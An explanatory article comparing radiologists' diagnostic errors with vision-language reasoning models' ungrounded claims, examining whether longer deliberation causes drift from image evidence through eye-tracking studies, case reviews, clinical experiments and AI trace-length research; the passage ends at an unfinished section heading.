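# Why longer reasoning can drift from the evidence, in clinicians and in AI models

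## What it means for reasoning to lose contact with the evidence

Radiologists look at an image, think about it and write a report. Vision-language models, AI models that take images and text as input and write text, now do a similar job with photographs, charts and medical scans. Either can end with a statement that the image does not support, sometimes after reading the image correctly at first. Researchers in both fields want to know when and why longer deliberation makes such statements more likely. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) lists studies of radiologists' errors going back to 1949. Most of the work on reasoning in AI models is from 2025 and 2026.

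Radiology Today (2009) printed the reports from one case. A radiologist noticed a density on a chest film and could not tell whether it was overlapping shadows, a dense patch of rib or a nodule (a small rounded growth) in the lung. The report suggested a granuloma, a lump of inflamed tissue that is usually harmless. Three months later the same radiologist found the density unchanged but now suspected overlapping blood vessels, another harmless explanation. The radiologist hedged both times, recommending another film in the first report and suggesting a CT scan in the second. Nobody took further images for a year, and by then the patient had a large tumour, which a biopsy showed to be cancer.

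*Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an AI model. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an open-weight model, correctly wrote that a beach sign in a photograph pointed left. It later wrote that all the signs pointed right, and its final answer followed that incorrect statement.

### A test for grounding

The evidence is the image, document or case file supplied for the task, not what the reasoner remembers or expects. A claim is grounded in the evidence if it would change when the relevant part of the evidence changed. For example, a grounded claim about which way a beach sign points in a photograph would change if the sign were turned around.

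*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) has an example that fails this test. Qwen3-VL-8B received a picture of a chair floating in the air and described the chair as "resting on its legs atop the rug". That description fits most chairs in most rooms, and it could stay the same if the chair in the picture were on the floor. The source of such sentences is usually called a language prior, meaning what a model predicts from text patterns alone, whatever the image shows.

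An ungrounded claim is a statement that is presented as coming from the supplied evidence but is not supported by it. Counting these claims is the practical way to measure the problem, but it underestimates it, because claims based on prior expectations often happen to match the evidence. For example, a model that calls every banana yellow will describe most photographs of bananas correctly, and its failure to use the image will show only when the banana is another color, such as green.

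The test also depends on which part of the evidence counts as relevant. If the density had been absent from that first chest film, the report would surely have changed, so the claim that something was there was grounded. The reports don't show whether the word "granuloma" would have changed if the density had looked more like a cancer. Experimenters can test this with a model by editing the picture and running the model again with the same question. The same test is harder with a radiologist, who may remember the film from the first reading.

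### Perceptual and cognitive errors

Radiologists divide their errors into perceptual and cognitive ones. In a perceptual error, the radiologist does not notice or report an abnormality that is visible in retrospect. Brady estimates that these make up 60–80% of the total. In a cognitive error, also called an interpretive error, the radiologist notices the finding but misunderstands it or gives it the wrong weight. Interpreting the density first as a granuloma and then as blood vessels looks like a cognitive error.

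A New Zealand case shows the perceptual kind. Vanessa Caldwell, the country's Deputy Health and Disability Commissioner, investigated a radiologist who had reported two chest X-rays, eight months apart, without mentioning a mass in the right lung. An expert adviser measured it at 28 mm on the earlier film and 32 mm on the later one. To limit hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how visible an answer was once the outcome is known, the adviser first read the films without knowing the diagnosis. He then gave them to five fairly junior colleagues with the original clinical history, and all five saw a suspicious mass on both. The radiologist fairly objected that anyone asked for such a review already suspects a miss, but that hardly explains why all five saw the mass.

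A written report often cannot show which kind of error occurred. In another New Zealand complaint, before the Health and Disability Commissioner, a radiologist agreed that he should have reported a lesion at the base of a patient's lung, but he could no longer recall whether he had seen it and left it out or had never seen it.

Eye tracking gives some of the missing information. The researchers Kundel and Nodine recorded where radiologists looked on chest films and sorted the missed nodules by dwell time, which is how long the eyes rest on one region of an image. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* sets out their rule:

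- a search error, if the gaze never landed on the nodule
- a recognition error, if it stayed within 2.8 degrees of the nodule for less than 600 milliseconds
- a decision error, if it stayed longer than that

Of the errors that eye tracking can identify, a decision error under this rule comes closest to reasoning a finding away. This is still an inference, because a long gaze does not show what the reader thought.

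Researchers also draw the line between perceptual and cognitive errors in different places. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* classifies an error as perceptual when a radiologist inspects the right area but fails to recognise the disease. Satisfaction of search, the tendency to miss further abnormalities after finding a first one, is hard to classify for a different reason. The error is perceptual in that the reader doesn't notice the later findings, but this happens because the reader has stopped looking.

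### How a model consults an image

A vision-language model processes its input and output as tokens, each a piece of a word or a patch of an image. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (Zheng, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes how an encoder turns the image into numerical features, which a further component converts into the format the language model uses for words. The model then writes one token at a time. At each step, a mechanism called attention gives every earlier token a weight, and tokens with more weight contribute more to the choice of the next one. The visual attention share is the fraction of the weight on image tokens at a given step. Because the weights add up to one, any weight given to newly written words is unavailable to the image.

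Developers train a reasoning model to write out intermediate reasoning, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. The trace can run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the model can still attend to all of them along with the image.

A clinician who doubts a reading can look at the film again and notice details they missed the first time. A model usually encodes the image once, at the start, and then attends to that stored encoding, so it receives no new pixels when its reasoning trace includes a phrase like "let me look at the sign again".

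The image stays in the model's context throughout, though, so the model could in principle check any sentence of its trace against it. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, tested whether models do this by putting one false statement about the picture at the start of the trace and letting ten open-weight models continue. On questions about everyday scenes that the models could answer unaided, they got back to the right answer only half the time. When a text passage replaced the picture, they recovered 86% of the time. So models don't always use the evidence they have, and these models had much more trouble checking against pictures than against text.

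The division into perceptual and cognitive errors applies only roughly to models. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) calls it a perceptual failure when the evidence a model extracts from an image lacks the detail the decision depends on. In a process failure, the model has extracted that detail, but its answer does not follow from it. Some evidence suggests that process failures are common. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers could still decode the visual evidence from a model's internal activations when the model had answered from its prior.

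*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) defines perception errors differently, counting any trace that gets visual details wrong, including by describing details that are not in the image. The beach sign error would count, even though the model first read the sign correctly. In radiology, the same mistake would probably be classed as an error of interpretation. Percentages of "perceptual" errors from the two fields therefore do not measure the same thing.

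### Three meanings of "longer"

Longer deliberation normally means more time on a case for a clinician, while for a reasoning model it means more reasoning text before the answer. Studies of captions and other free-form output often measure where a claim appears within a long text instead. Zheng and colleagues, for example, divided the position of each object's name by the length of the description and found that objects absent from the image appeared disproportionately late.

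One of these quantities can easily be large while another is small. A radiologist may study a film for ten minutes and write one line. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 1,420 tokens of reasoning, often to pick one option in a multiple-choice question. A finding that invented objects cluster at the end of captions does not by itself justify a radiologist reading faster or a developer shortening traces.

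### Selection, accumulation and drift

If long deliberation and error go together in some set of cases, the association could have at least three causes, which call for different remedies.

One reason longer reasoning can go with more errors is selection, since hard cases take longer. A radiologist might spend two minutes on each easy film and misread 2% of them, and spend ten minutes on each hard film and misread 20%. The long readings would be wrong ten times as often, even though the extra eight minutes may have prevented errors. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, found this pattern in models that solve mathematics problems in text. In one model, longer traces tended to have wrong answers (a correlation of −0.252). They then compared short and long traces in which the same model followed the same plan on the same question, and the long trace had at least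 1.5 times as many tokens. The link nearly disappeared, with the longer trace only half a percentage point less accurate across 13 independently trained reasoning models.

That is good evidence for selection, but a comparison within the same plan cannot detect whether long reasoning does harm by leading a model to drop a good plan for a bad one. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) fixes only the question and lets the plan vary. On questions that a model solved some of the time, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of the correct attempts, and fell for attempts that were much shorter or much longer. This does not rule out selection either, since an attempt may run long because the model is stuck. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) interprets DeepSeek-R1's long traces as a sign of struggling, while in Qwen3-30B-Thinking accuracy hardly depended on length. Experimenters can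 avoid this problem by setting the length themselves. They can give clinicians a time limit. With models they can use early decision, which Tian and colleagues applied by cutting a trace short at a comma, full stop or line break and asking for the answer immediately.

Errors can accumulate even when cases do not differ, because more claims give more chances to err even if each claim is as reliable as the last. If every claim has a probability *p* of being wrong and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* claims is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 2% per claim, that is 18% for 10 claims and 64% for 50. The error rate per claim stays at 2%, so length will appear harmful in a study that counts outputs with any error, but not in one that counts errors per claim.

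Treating errors as independent is a strong assumption, because an early mistake may lead to others. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that injecting errors into a model's history made its later steps less accurate on long step-by-step tasks. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show this effect.

Drift is the more worrying possibility because each claim is less tied to the evidence than the one before. In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose that this happens in vision-language models because longer reasoning draws attention away from the image and the model relies increasingly on language priors. Drift can be hard to spot in short outputs. If the error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with every claim, the chance of at least one error in 10 claims is 22%, only slightly above the 18% from accumulation alone,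 where the rate stays at 2%. In 50 claims, the chance is 90% with drift and 64% without it.

A rising error rate per claim rules out pure accumulation, but it does not establish drift, because selection can also operate within a single output. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, with no source text. The share of correct facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. Their experiments suggested that the model had used up the facts it could recall reliably and moved on to ones it recalled less reliably. The late errors in captions may have a similar cause. When Zheng and colleagues cropped the images, leaving less to describe, the invented objects appeared earlier.

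A fair test of drift therefore has to hold the claim constant and vary only when the model makes it. Ma and colleagues came close to this by tracking what four models wrote about the same detail of the same image each time the trace returned to it. In the groups of traces they compared, accuracy stayed within one percentage point from the first mention to the last. This is evidence against drift in accuracy, at least for those models. It is weaker evidence about drift in grounding, because a model that copies its own earlier sentence keeps that sentence's accuracy without consulting the image, and 91% of the samples contained at least one such repetition. Distinguishing copying from looking requires changing the image partway through the trace. Ma and colleagues report that other researchers have done this and that the models rarely detected the change.

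## Case reviews and eye tracking of radiologists

In case reviews, colleagues look back at an image and the radiologist's report and decide what went wrong. They usually attribute most errors to perception and fewer to reasoning away a visible finding. But eye tracking shows that radiologists often look for two or three seconds at an abnormality they then leave out of the report.

### What case reviews count

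Radiologists' error rates depend heavily on which images researchers choose. Garland, who did some of the earliest studies, compared radiologists' readings with an expert consensus and found errors on 33% of films that contained an abnormality. In ordinary practice, which includes normal images, the rate is about 4%. Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019) give both figures in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* and add that the rate on abnormal images has not improved in seventy years. Both figures can be right because a radiologist who misses a third of abnormalities will still read most patients' images correctly if most patients have no abnormality.

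Much of the evidence on types of error comes from problem case conferences, where radiologists discuss readings that went wrong. In 1992 Renfrew and co-authors classified 182 cases from such conferences at a US university hospital. According to Brady, the largest groups were missed abnormalities and faulty reasoning, which included false alarms and overly short lists of possible diagnoses as well as misinterpretation. Waite and colleagues instead group the false alarms with the misses, and report that these made up 43% of cases.

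Kim and Mansfield published a finer scheme in 2014, based on 1,269 errors in 656 examinations at a US Army medical centre. In 42% of the errors, the radiologist had missed a visible abnormality for no identifiable reason. Another 42% were misses with a suspected cause:

- satisfaction of search (22%)
- a finding outside the area of interest or at its edge (7%)
- uncritical reliance on an earlier report (6%)
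- failure to consult earlier images (5%)
- an inaccurate or incomplete clinical history (2%)

Only 9% of the errors were faulty reasoning, meaning that the radiologist saw the abnormality but attributed it to the wrong cause. But relying on an earlier report can also produce an ungrounded claim, because the radiologist repeats an old conclusion as though the new image supported it.

Brady's split of 60–80% perceptual and 20–40% cognitive errors has a similar origin. Waite and colleagues trace the 60–80% to two earlier studies that counted missed findings. In routine work nobody records where a radiologist looked, so reviewers usually call every omission perceptual. Waite and colleagues do the same, though they note that some omissions are technically decision errors. A radiologist who sees a density, decides after some thought that it is a blood vessel, and writes nothing is therefore counted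 as not having seen it. The radiologist who suggested a granuloma on the chest film would have been counted the same way without writing down that harmless explanation.

Hindsight also inflates the number of misses. Brady cites a 1993 study by Harvey and colleagues, in which reviewers examined the earlier mammograms of women who later turned out to have breast cancer. The reviewers found signs of cancer in 41% of cases when reading blind and in 75% when they knew about the later findings.

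Some apparent errors may be ordinary inconsistency. In a 2010 study that Brady describes, three experienced radiologists reread 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans blind. They had major disagreements with a colleague's report 26% of the time and with their own earlier reports 32% of the time.

### Where radiologists look when they miss a nodule

When Kundel and Nodine sorted missed nodules by dwell time, about 30% were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) reports similar proportions from a variety of studies. If omissions make up 60–80% of all errors in the case reviews, and 45% of omissions are decision errors, then counting those as cognitive would raise the cognitive share of all errors from the usual 20–40% to 56–67%. This calculation is rough, since nodules on chest films may not be typical of what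 radiologists miss.

*Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images* (Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel, 1993) summarises the group's earlier recordings, in which radiologists also looked at length at about 65% of the tumours they missed. Their gaze lasted an average of 2.44 seconds on a missed tumour, 2.76 seconds on a correctly reported one and 0.51 seconds on a tumour-free region that they correctly passed over. The group therefore tried showing radiologists the spots they had looked at for a long time.

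Manning, Ethell and Donovan, in *Detection or decision errors?*, tracked four radiologists' eye movements and got a similar result. The radiologists had looked at every nodule they missed, for more than a second in 65% of cases and for 3.1 seconds on average. The researchers also scored how conspicuous each nodule was from its size, contrast, edge sharpness and surroundings, and found no significant difference between missed and detected nodules. They accept that the score may be at fault, but they favor the explanation that some nodules look too much like normal anatomy for even experienced readers to tell them apart reliably.

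People can't reliably report where they looked, so asking them can't replace eye tracking. In an experiment Wu and Wolfe describe, people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked where they thought they had looked. They were no more accurate than when they guessed where someone else would have looked. This makes it more believable that the New Zealand radiologist could not recall whether he had seen the lesion he left out.

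Most of these recordings are of people reading chest films. A CT scan is a stack of many images, and Wu and Wolfe suspect that search errors cause a larger share of misses in CT than in chest films. In one study they cite, radiologists searched only 26% of the lung on average, but that part contained 75% of the nodules. Radiologists can also miss things they look at. When researchers put a picture of a gorilla into a lung CT scan, 20 of 24 radiologists failed to notice it, even though their gaze rested on it for an average of 329 milliseconds.

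### Why a wrong "no" often follows a long look

In *Time-dependent observer errors in pulmonary nodule detection*, Manning, Barker-Mill and colleagues (2006) tracked the eye movements of eight radiologists, eight radiographers (the staff who take the images) and eight first-year radiography students, using 120 chest images. Whenever someone looked at a spot for more than three seconds in total and then decided not to report a nodule there, the decision was wrong.

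The table shows how long the radiologists and the students looked before each kind of decision. "Half" is the time by which they had made half of those decisions, and "all" is the length of the longest look.

| Decision | Radiologists, half | Radiologists, all | Students, half | Students, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly passed over normal tissue | 0.79 s | 2.25 s | 0.68 s | 3.0 s |
| Missed a nodule | 1.0 s | 4.75 s | 1.5 s | 8.0 s |
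| Correctly reported a nodule | 2.2 s | 5.0 s | 3.8 s | 12.0 s |
| Reported a nodule that was not there | 2.2 s | 5.5 s | 2.0 s | 10.0 s |

A warning after three seconds of looking would come too late for most misses by radiologists. Only about 10% of their misses followed a look that long, and half followed a look of one second or less.

The radiologists also tended to look longer at nodules they reported correctly than at nodules they missed, so long looks go with nodules and with normal tissue that resembles them, not with errors in general. Most of a normal lung needs only a glance, which produces many quick, correct negatives. A spot that a reader looks at for three seconds probably resembles a nodule, so "no" is more likely to be wrong however long the reader thinks about it. This is selection again, because the difficult spot causes both the long look and the error. Manning and colleagues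 similarly suggest that readers should learn that a feature suspicious enough to hold their attention for more than two seconds is "probably not innocent".

The same data could also mean that deliberation sometimes does harm. When observers looked at normal tissue for more than three seconds, every recorded decision was a false report of a nodule. They may have talked themselves into seeing one, or the tissue may have looked like a nodule from the start. Dwell times cannot distinguish these explanations, especially since part of a long look may come after the decision, while the observer is marking the spot.

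The three-second result also depends on how common nodules were. The study used three sets of images, with nodule prevalences of 12%, 50% and 82%. In breast screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred has a cancer that the readers detect. Many more of the suspicious spots there will be harmless, so a "no" after a long look should be right much more often. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* (Van De Luecht and Reed, 2021) reviewed 25 eye-tracking studies and warned against generalising from this one. It also cites work in which readers who expected many nodules looked at the ones they missed for 0.31 seconds and the ones they found for 1.75 seconds.

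Researchers also dispute using a single viewing-time cut-off to separate recognition errors from decision errors. Kundel and Nodine used 600 milliseconds, while Manning's group used one second in the study of four radiologists. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, object that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. A radiologist who looks at a subtle lesion for two seconds may have failed to recognise it rather than considered and rejected it.

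Berbaum and colleagues tried to check this by asking radiologists to talk through their search as they read chest films with more than one abnormality. Judging by what the radiologists said, fewer of the misses were conscious decisions than the dwell times had suggested. If that holds more widely, the estimates of 45% for decision errors and 56–67% for cognitive errors overall are both too high. However, the radiologists also missed fewer abnormalities when they talked, so the method changed the behaviour it was meant to measure.

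### Early finds and late errors in mammography

Time spent on a whole case measures deliberation better than dwell time does. *Time course of perception and decision making during mammographic interpretation* (Nodine and Mello-Thoms, 2002) recorded both as three experienced mammographers and six trainees read 40 cases, half of which had a suspicious lesion. The mammographers found 71% of the lesions within 25 seconds, while the trainees found 46% within 40 seconds. Searching longer revealed few new lesions and raised the risk of error.

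The cause may be similar to the one in GPT-4o's longer biographies. Mammographers find the obvious lesions early, which leaves them with subtle lesions and misleading normal tissue. Stopping at 25 seconds would avoid the late false alarms, but it would also miss any lesions found later. The study included only 20 lesions and three experts, too few to estimate reliably how many would be missed.

A much larger study, *Association between time spent interpreting, level of confidence, and accuracy*, suggests the opposite. It covers 11,484 readings of screening mammograms by 119 radiologists. Among cancer cases, the probability of a correct positive reading rose by a factor of 1.12 with each extra minute of viewing, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. But the radiologists also spent longer on images with significant findings, so spotting the cancer may have caused the extra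 viewing time, not the reverse.

In a screening trial in Oslo, readers missed some cancers after slow readings and others after fast ones. For ordinary digital mammograms, *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* reports a median reading time of 32 seconds for normal cases that readers correctly cleared, 48 seconds for missed cancers and at least 88 seconds for detected cancers. But readers spent less time on a fifth of the missed cancers than on a typical normal case.

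The fast misses were more common among spiculated (star-shaped) cancers that readers detected only with tomosynthesis, which takes X-ray slices through the breast. In one arm of the trial, the median reading time for these cancers was 224 seconds when a reader reported the cancer and 58.5 seconds when a reader missed it. In 13 of 28 cases where the tumour warranted action, the reader who missed it had spent less time than the median for a normal case, so lengthy reasoning is very unlikely to explain those misses.

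### Stopping too soon after a first finding

Satisfaction of search may be another error that more looking would prevent. The name comes from a 1960s idea that radiologists feel satisfied after finding one abnormality and stop searching too early. Adamo and colleagues describe two rival explanations. Finding one abnormality may prime the radiologist to look for similar ones and overlook different ones, or it may use up attention and working memory needed to find the next one.

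To test early stopping, researchers usually add an artificial nodule to an image that already contains an abnormality, and check whether readers miss the original one more often. When Berbaum and colleagues did this with chest films in 1991, radiologists missed more of the original abnormalities but did not spend less time on the films. In a later eye-tracking study of chest films, which Wu and Wolfe describe, 35% of these misses were recognition errors and 58% were decision errors, so the readers had looked at nearly all the abnormalities they missed. Kundel, Nodine and Toto (1999), in *Eye-position study of the effects of a verbal prompt and pictorial backgrounds*, likewise found that other prominent abnormalities did not change how readers searched but made it harder for them to recognise nodules.

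Total reading time is a poor test of early stopping, however, because it includes the time spent on the first finding. In a 2013 study of chest CT scans, Berbaum's group measured that time separately from the rest of the search. Readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained the added nodule and 12 seconds less on the remaining slices, so their total time did not change significantly even though they had cut the rest of the search short.

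Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, examined the same distinction in a more tightly controlled task. They asked 60 people with no radiology training to find faint, semi-transparent faces hidden in pictures of forests. Each picture contained up to two faces, and participants had an average of 30 seconds per picture. Participants found a hard-to-see face 58% of the time when it was alone, but only 48% of the time when the picture also contained an easy-to-see one.

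They also gave up sooner after finding one face. When they missed the hard face, they had searched for 16.5 seconds if it was the only face, and for 12.8 seconds if they had already found the easy one. These times exclude reporting the easy face.

The way researchers select pictures can also exaggerate this effect. If they look only at pictures where people found the easy face first, they leave out those where the hard face happened to be easy enough to find first. After correcting for this, Hollingworth and colleagues calculated that people would have found 55% of the hard faces in the remaining pictures if finding the easy face first made no difference, but people found 46%.

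The effect was larger in a smaller version with 18 radiologists, whose detection of the hard face fell from 69% to 50%. They, too, stopped searching earlier after a first find.

This is good evidence that people stop early, but weaker evidence that stopping early causes the misses. Participants who searched longer after a first find detected more of the hard faces (a correlation of 0.54), but careful people may both search longer and see better. The participants also searched images of forests, not X-rays. Early stopping is probably one of several causes, and a radiologist who took the mammography results as a reason to stop at 25 seconds would be at greater risk of such misses.

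### Long sessions and long readings

A radiologist can work for hours while spending less than a minute on each case, so the effects of a long session are separate from those of long deliberation on a single case. During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss more aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes, and psychologists have since expected detection to get worse during a session.

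Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, looked for this decline in 360 experts' readings of mammograms from 1,069,566 women in the English breast screening programme. Over as many as 200 consecutive cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, the experts' rate of cancer detection did not change detectably, while the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. Overall accuracy rose because there were fewer false alarms.

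The mix of cases is unlikely to explain this, because in one arm of the trial that supplied the data, two experts read each batch in opposite orders and both recalled fewer women as they went on.

The average time the experts spent on each case also fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds as the session continued. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts both ended their searches sooner and became less willing to call something suspicious. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms even if the time per case stayed the same, so less deliberation may not be why the experts did better.

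A stricter threshold can also make readers miss some cancers, depending on how readily they recalled women to begin with. In Norwegian data on 610,104 women, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases of a session, and the number of cancers detected fell by 5%.

Readers speed up in the laboratory too. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* reports that time per case fell by 9% over a session of 100 CT scans and by 23% over a session of 50 mammograms. Comparing performance at the start and end of a session therefore mixes the effects of practice and fatigue with the effect of spending less time on each case.

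## Experiments on whether clinicians do better when they think longer

Eye tracking and reading times cannot show whether long deliberation causes errors, because clinicians look longer at difficult images. Researchers who study diagnosis from written cases have more control, because they can tell doctors to hurry or to take care, and can plant a wrong diagnosis and measure its effect. Most of their participants are medical students or residents (doctors in specialist training). Telling residents to slow down has made little difference to their accuracy, while giving them a diagnosis to consider has often changed it a lot.

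### The dispute over fast and slow thinking

Much of this research relies on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast and automatic, as when a doctor recognises a familiar disease at once. System 2 is slow and deliberate, as when the doctor lists the symptoms and works out which diseases could explain them.

The emergency physician Pat Croskerry and others blame many diagnostic errors on System 1, whose mental shortcuts can cause systematic mistakes called cognitive biases. In availability bias, a doctor who has recently seen a disease diagnoses it too readily in the next patient. In premature closure, a doctor settles on a diagnosis before getting the information that would test it. Croskerry's remedy is to teach doctors to notice when a shortcut may mislead them and to override it (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020, *Review of the Basics of Cognitive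 Error in Emergency Medicine*).

Norman, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, cite a review of 100 diagnostic errors that linked about 68% of them to a cognitive bias, mostly premature closure, but they doubt that reviewers can recognise biases reliably. In an experiment they describe, experts on diagnostic error looked for biases in accounts of cases that had two equally likely diagnoses. The experts hardly agreed on which biases were present. They also found twice as many biases when the account ended with a test result showing that the doctor had chosen the wrong diagnosis, even though the doctor's reasoning was the same.

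Norman, Monteiro and colleagues argue that errors arise in both fast (System 1) and slow (System 2) thinking, and that missing knowledge is a major cause. A resident who has never learned how Addison's disease presents is unlikely to diagnose it by thinking for another minute. System 2 also depends on working memory, which has little capacity, so a long analysis can produce errors of its own. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024) go further and attribute errors to a lack of access to the right knowledge, whichever system the doctor is using.

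Those who blame most errors on hasty intuition predict that doctors will do better when they slow down, while those who blame missing knowledge predict little change. Drift would make doctors do worse the longer they think about the same case.

### Telling residents to slow down

In *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) tested whether second-year residents at three Canadian medical schools did better when they thought longer. Each resident diagnosed 20 internal medicine cases on a computer. In 2010 the researchers told 96 residents to be as quick as possible without making mistakes. In 2011 they told 108 others to be careful, thorough and reflective.

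The quick group took 69 seconds per case and got 44.5% right. The reflective group took 89 seconds and got 45.0% right, but the difference was not statistically significant. If each of the 4,080 diagnoses were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be about three percentage points. The result counts against a large average benefit or harm from the extra 20 seconds, but the study could easily have missed a small one.

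In both groups, residents took an average of 17 seconds longer on the cases they got wrong. The instruction to reflect added slightly more time than that to the average case, and accuracy did not fall, so the 17-second difference is weak evidence that long thinking causes errors. Both results are what we would expect from selection. Residents who did well in the national licensing examination tended to diagnose more accurately, which fits the argument about knowledge.

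The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers called it a controlled trial, but the groups were volunteers from different years, so a weaker group in 2011 could have hidden a real benefit of reflection. The residents also set their own pace, and 69 seconds is enough time for a good deal of deliberation, so the experiment probably compared some deliberation with slightly more.

Limiting the time gives a similar result. In *Diagnostic Errors*, trainees in oral and maxillofacial surgery had either 15 or 30 minutes for a set of written cases. The 30-minute group spent an average of 68 seconds per case, compared with 52 for the 15-minute group, and made slightly more errors, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.74).

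Extreme haste does seem to hurt. In another experiment cited in Norman and colleagues' 2017 review, researchers kept telling novices that they were falling behind, and the novices made more errors. The reminders may have made them anxious as well as fast. Another possible explanation is that accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off, and that most experiments compare times after that point.

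Average accuracy can also hide changes in both directions. If reflection led some residents to correct a wrong diagnosis and as many to abandon a right one, the two groups would still score the same. To detect this, researchers need an early and a final answer from the same person on the same case, as early decision provides for models. The review describes one experiment that came close, in which residents could revisit their first diagnoses. They changed few of them, and overall accuracy rose very slightly.

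### Comparing residents with themselves

*The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2021) timed 117 residents in the Netherlands and the United States as they each diagnosed eight written cases. It compared each resident's times for right and wrong diagnoses, to rule out the possibility that wrong diagnoses take longer simply because weaker residents are slower. Residents took an average of 115 seconds when they were right and 129 seconds when they were wrong (95% confidence interval for the difference, 4 to 24 seconds).

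The researchers also tested whether availability bias makes doctors both fast and wrong. Before the eight cases, the residents read six others that each came with a diagnosis, such as pneumonia, and rated how likely it was to be correct. Four of the eight cases resembled one of these six but had a different cause. A resident who repeated the earlier diagnosis for the similar case would show availability bias.

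Residents did not give the planted diagnosis significantly more often after seeing it, so the attempt to bias them failed. Staal and colleagues suggest that the cases had so many possible explanations that residents began to analyse them. In the few cases where the planted diagnosis seemed to have an influence, residents who gave it took 115 seconds, the same as for correct diagnoses, while residents who made other errors took 136 seconds. That would fit Croskerry's account of fast, biased errors. However, only 28 residents gave the planted diagnosis in these cases, and the difference in time from other errors could be due to chance (p = 0.082).

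Comparing residents with themselves removes the effect of differences in ability, and the researchers also adjusted for the average time each case took. Neither step accounts for cases that are hard for one resident and easy for another. A resident who has recently treated a tuberculosis infection may recognise the next one quickly, while a colleague who has never seen one takes longer and is more likely to be wrong.

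Staal and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the whole gap, because the residents judged their own performance poorly. They found that more confident residents were hardly more accurate overall. But individual residents were clearly more confident about the diagnoses they got right, and they rated the cases they got wrong as more complex, so difficulty remains a likely explanation. The experiment is good evidence that a quick diagnosis is not a warning sign, but it does not show that the extra 14 seconds did any harm.

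Wrong diagnoses do not always take longer. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, physicians chose which findings to look at. They spent a median of 5.9 minutes on the cases they solved and 4.8 minutes on those they did not, but the difference was not significant. In the solved cases, they spent longer on the results of technical examinations, 250 seconds against 199. Total time therefore includes both reading more evidence and thinking longer about the same evidence, and only the second would test whether longer reasoning drifts from the evidence.

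### How a suggested diagnosis changes what people see

Other experiments, many from McMaster University in Canada, vary which diagnosis people have in mind instead of how long they think. In *Effect of a Diagnostic Suggestion on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Leblanc, Norman and Brooks (2001) showed medical students and residents textbook photographs of patients. They first asked the participants how plausible a diagnosis was, giving them either the correct one or a believable alternative.

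Hannah and Brooks (2006) report in *Producing Biased Diagnoses With Unambiguous Stimuli* that this question shifted the probability of accepting the diagnosis by 20–70%. It also made participants more likely to report signs that fitted the suggestion. The diseases were fairly well known, such as lupus and stomach cancer.

People can change their minds about a diagnosis while keeping a description of the patient that the first diagnosis influenced. LeBlanc (2000), in *The influence of a tentative diagnosis on the identification of features*, used photographs and electrocardiograms (traces of the heart's electrical activity). Suggesting a second diagnosis had a large effect on people's conclusions but only a small one on the signs they reported. The vision-language models that repeated their own earlier descriptions without checking the image may have a similar problem.

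In *The Effects of Manipulating the Degree of Belief in a Diagnostic Hypothesis*, LeBlanc (1996) varied how likely novices thought a diagnosis was. Those who had the diagnosis in mind reported more of its features than those who did not, regardless of how strongly they believed it.

LeBlanc, Dore and colleagues taught students ten electrocardiogram diagnoses and later told some of them that each new trace showed one of three named possibilities. The suggested diagnosis influenced the features these students reported as much as it did when all ten diagnoses were possible.

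The bias can occur without time pressure or unclear evidence. Hannah and Brooks taught people to classify drawings of imaginary animals by their legs, tails and bodies, all of which were clearly visible. Participants had up to 30 seconds per drawing and nearly always finished sooner. Some of them looked for particular features instead of counting how many features fitted each species. When a drawing included a feature copied exactly from another species, these participants named that other species in 21% of their answers if the correct species had been suggested to them, and in 34% if the other species had been suggested.

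A correct hypothesis can help people notice more. Brooks, LeBlanc and Norman, in *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance* (2000), showed experts and students photographs that each contained a key sign of the patient's illness. Both groups often missed these supposedly obvious signs. When the researchers suggested the correct diagnosis, both groups noticed more of them, and they became better at detecting the signs, not just more willing to report them.

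The effect of considering a diagnosis early therefore depends on how often that diagnosis is right. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) reports a randomised trial with computer-simulated patients in which early suggestions made family doctors more accurate.

### Bending new evidence towards the leading diagnosis

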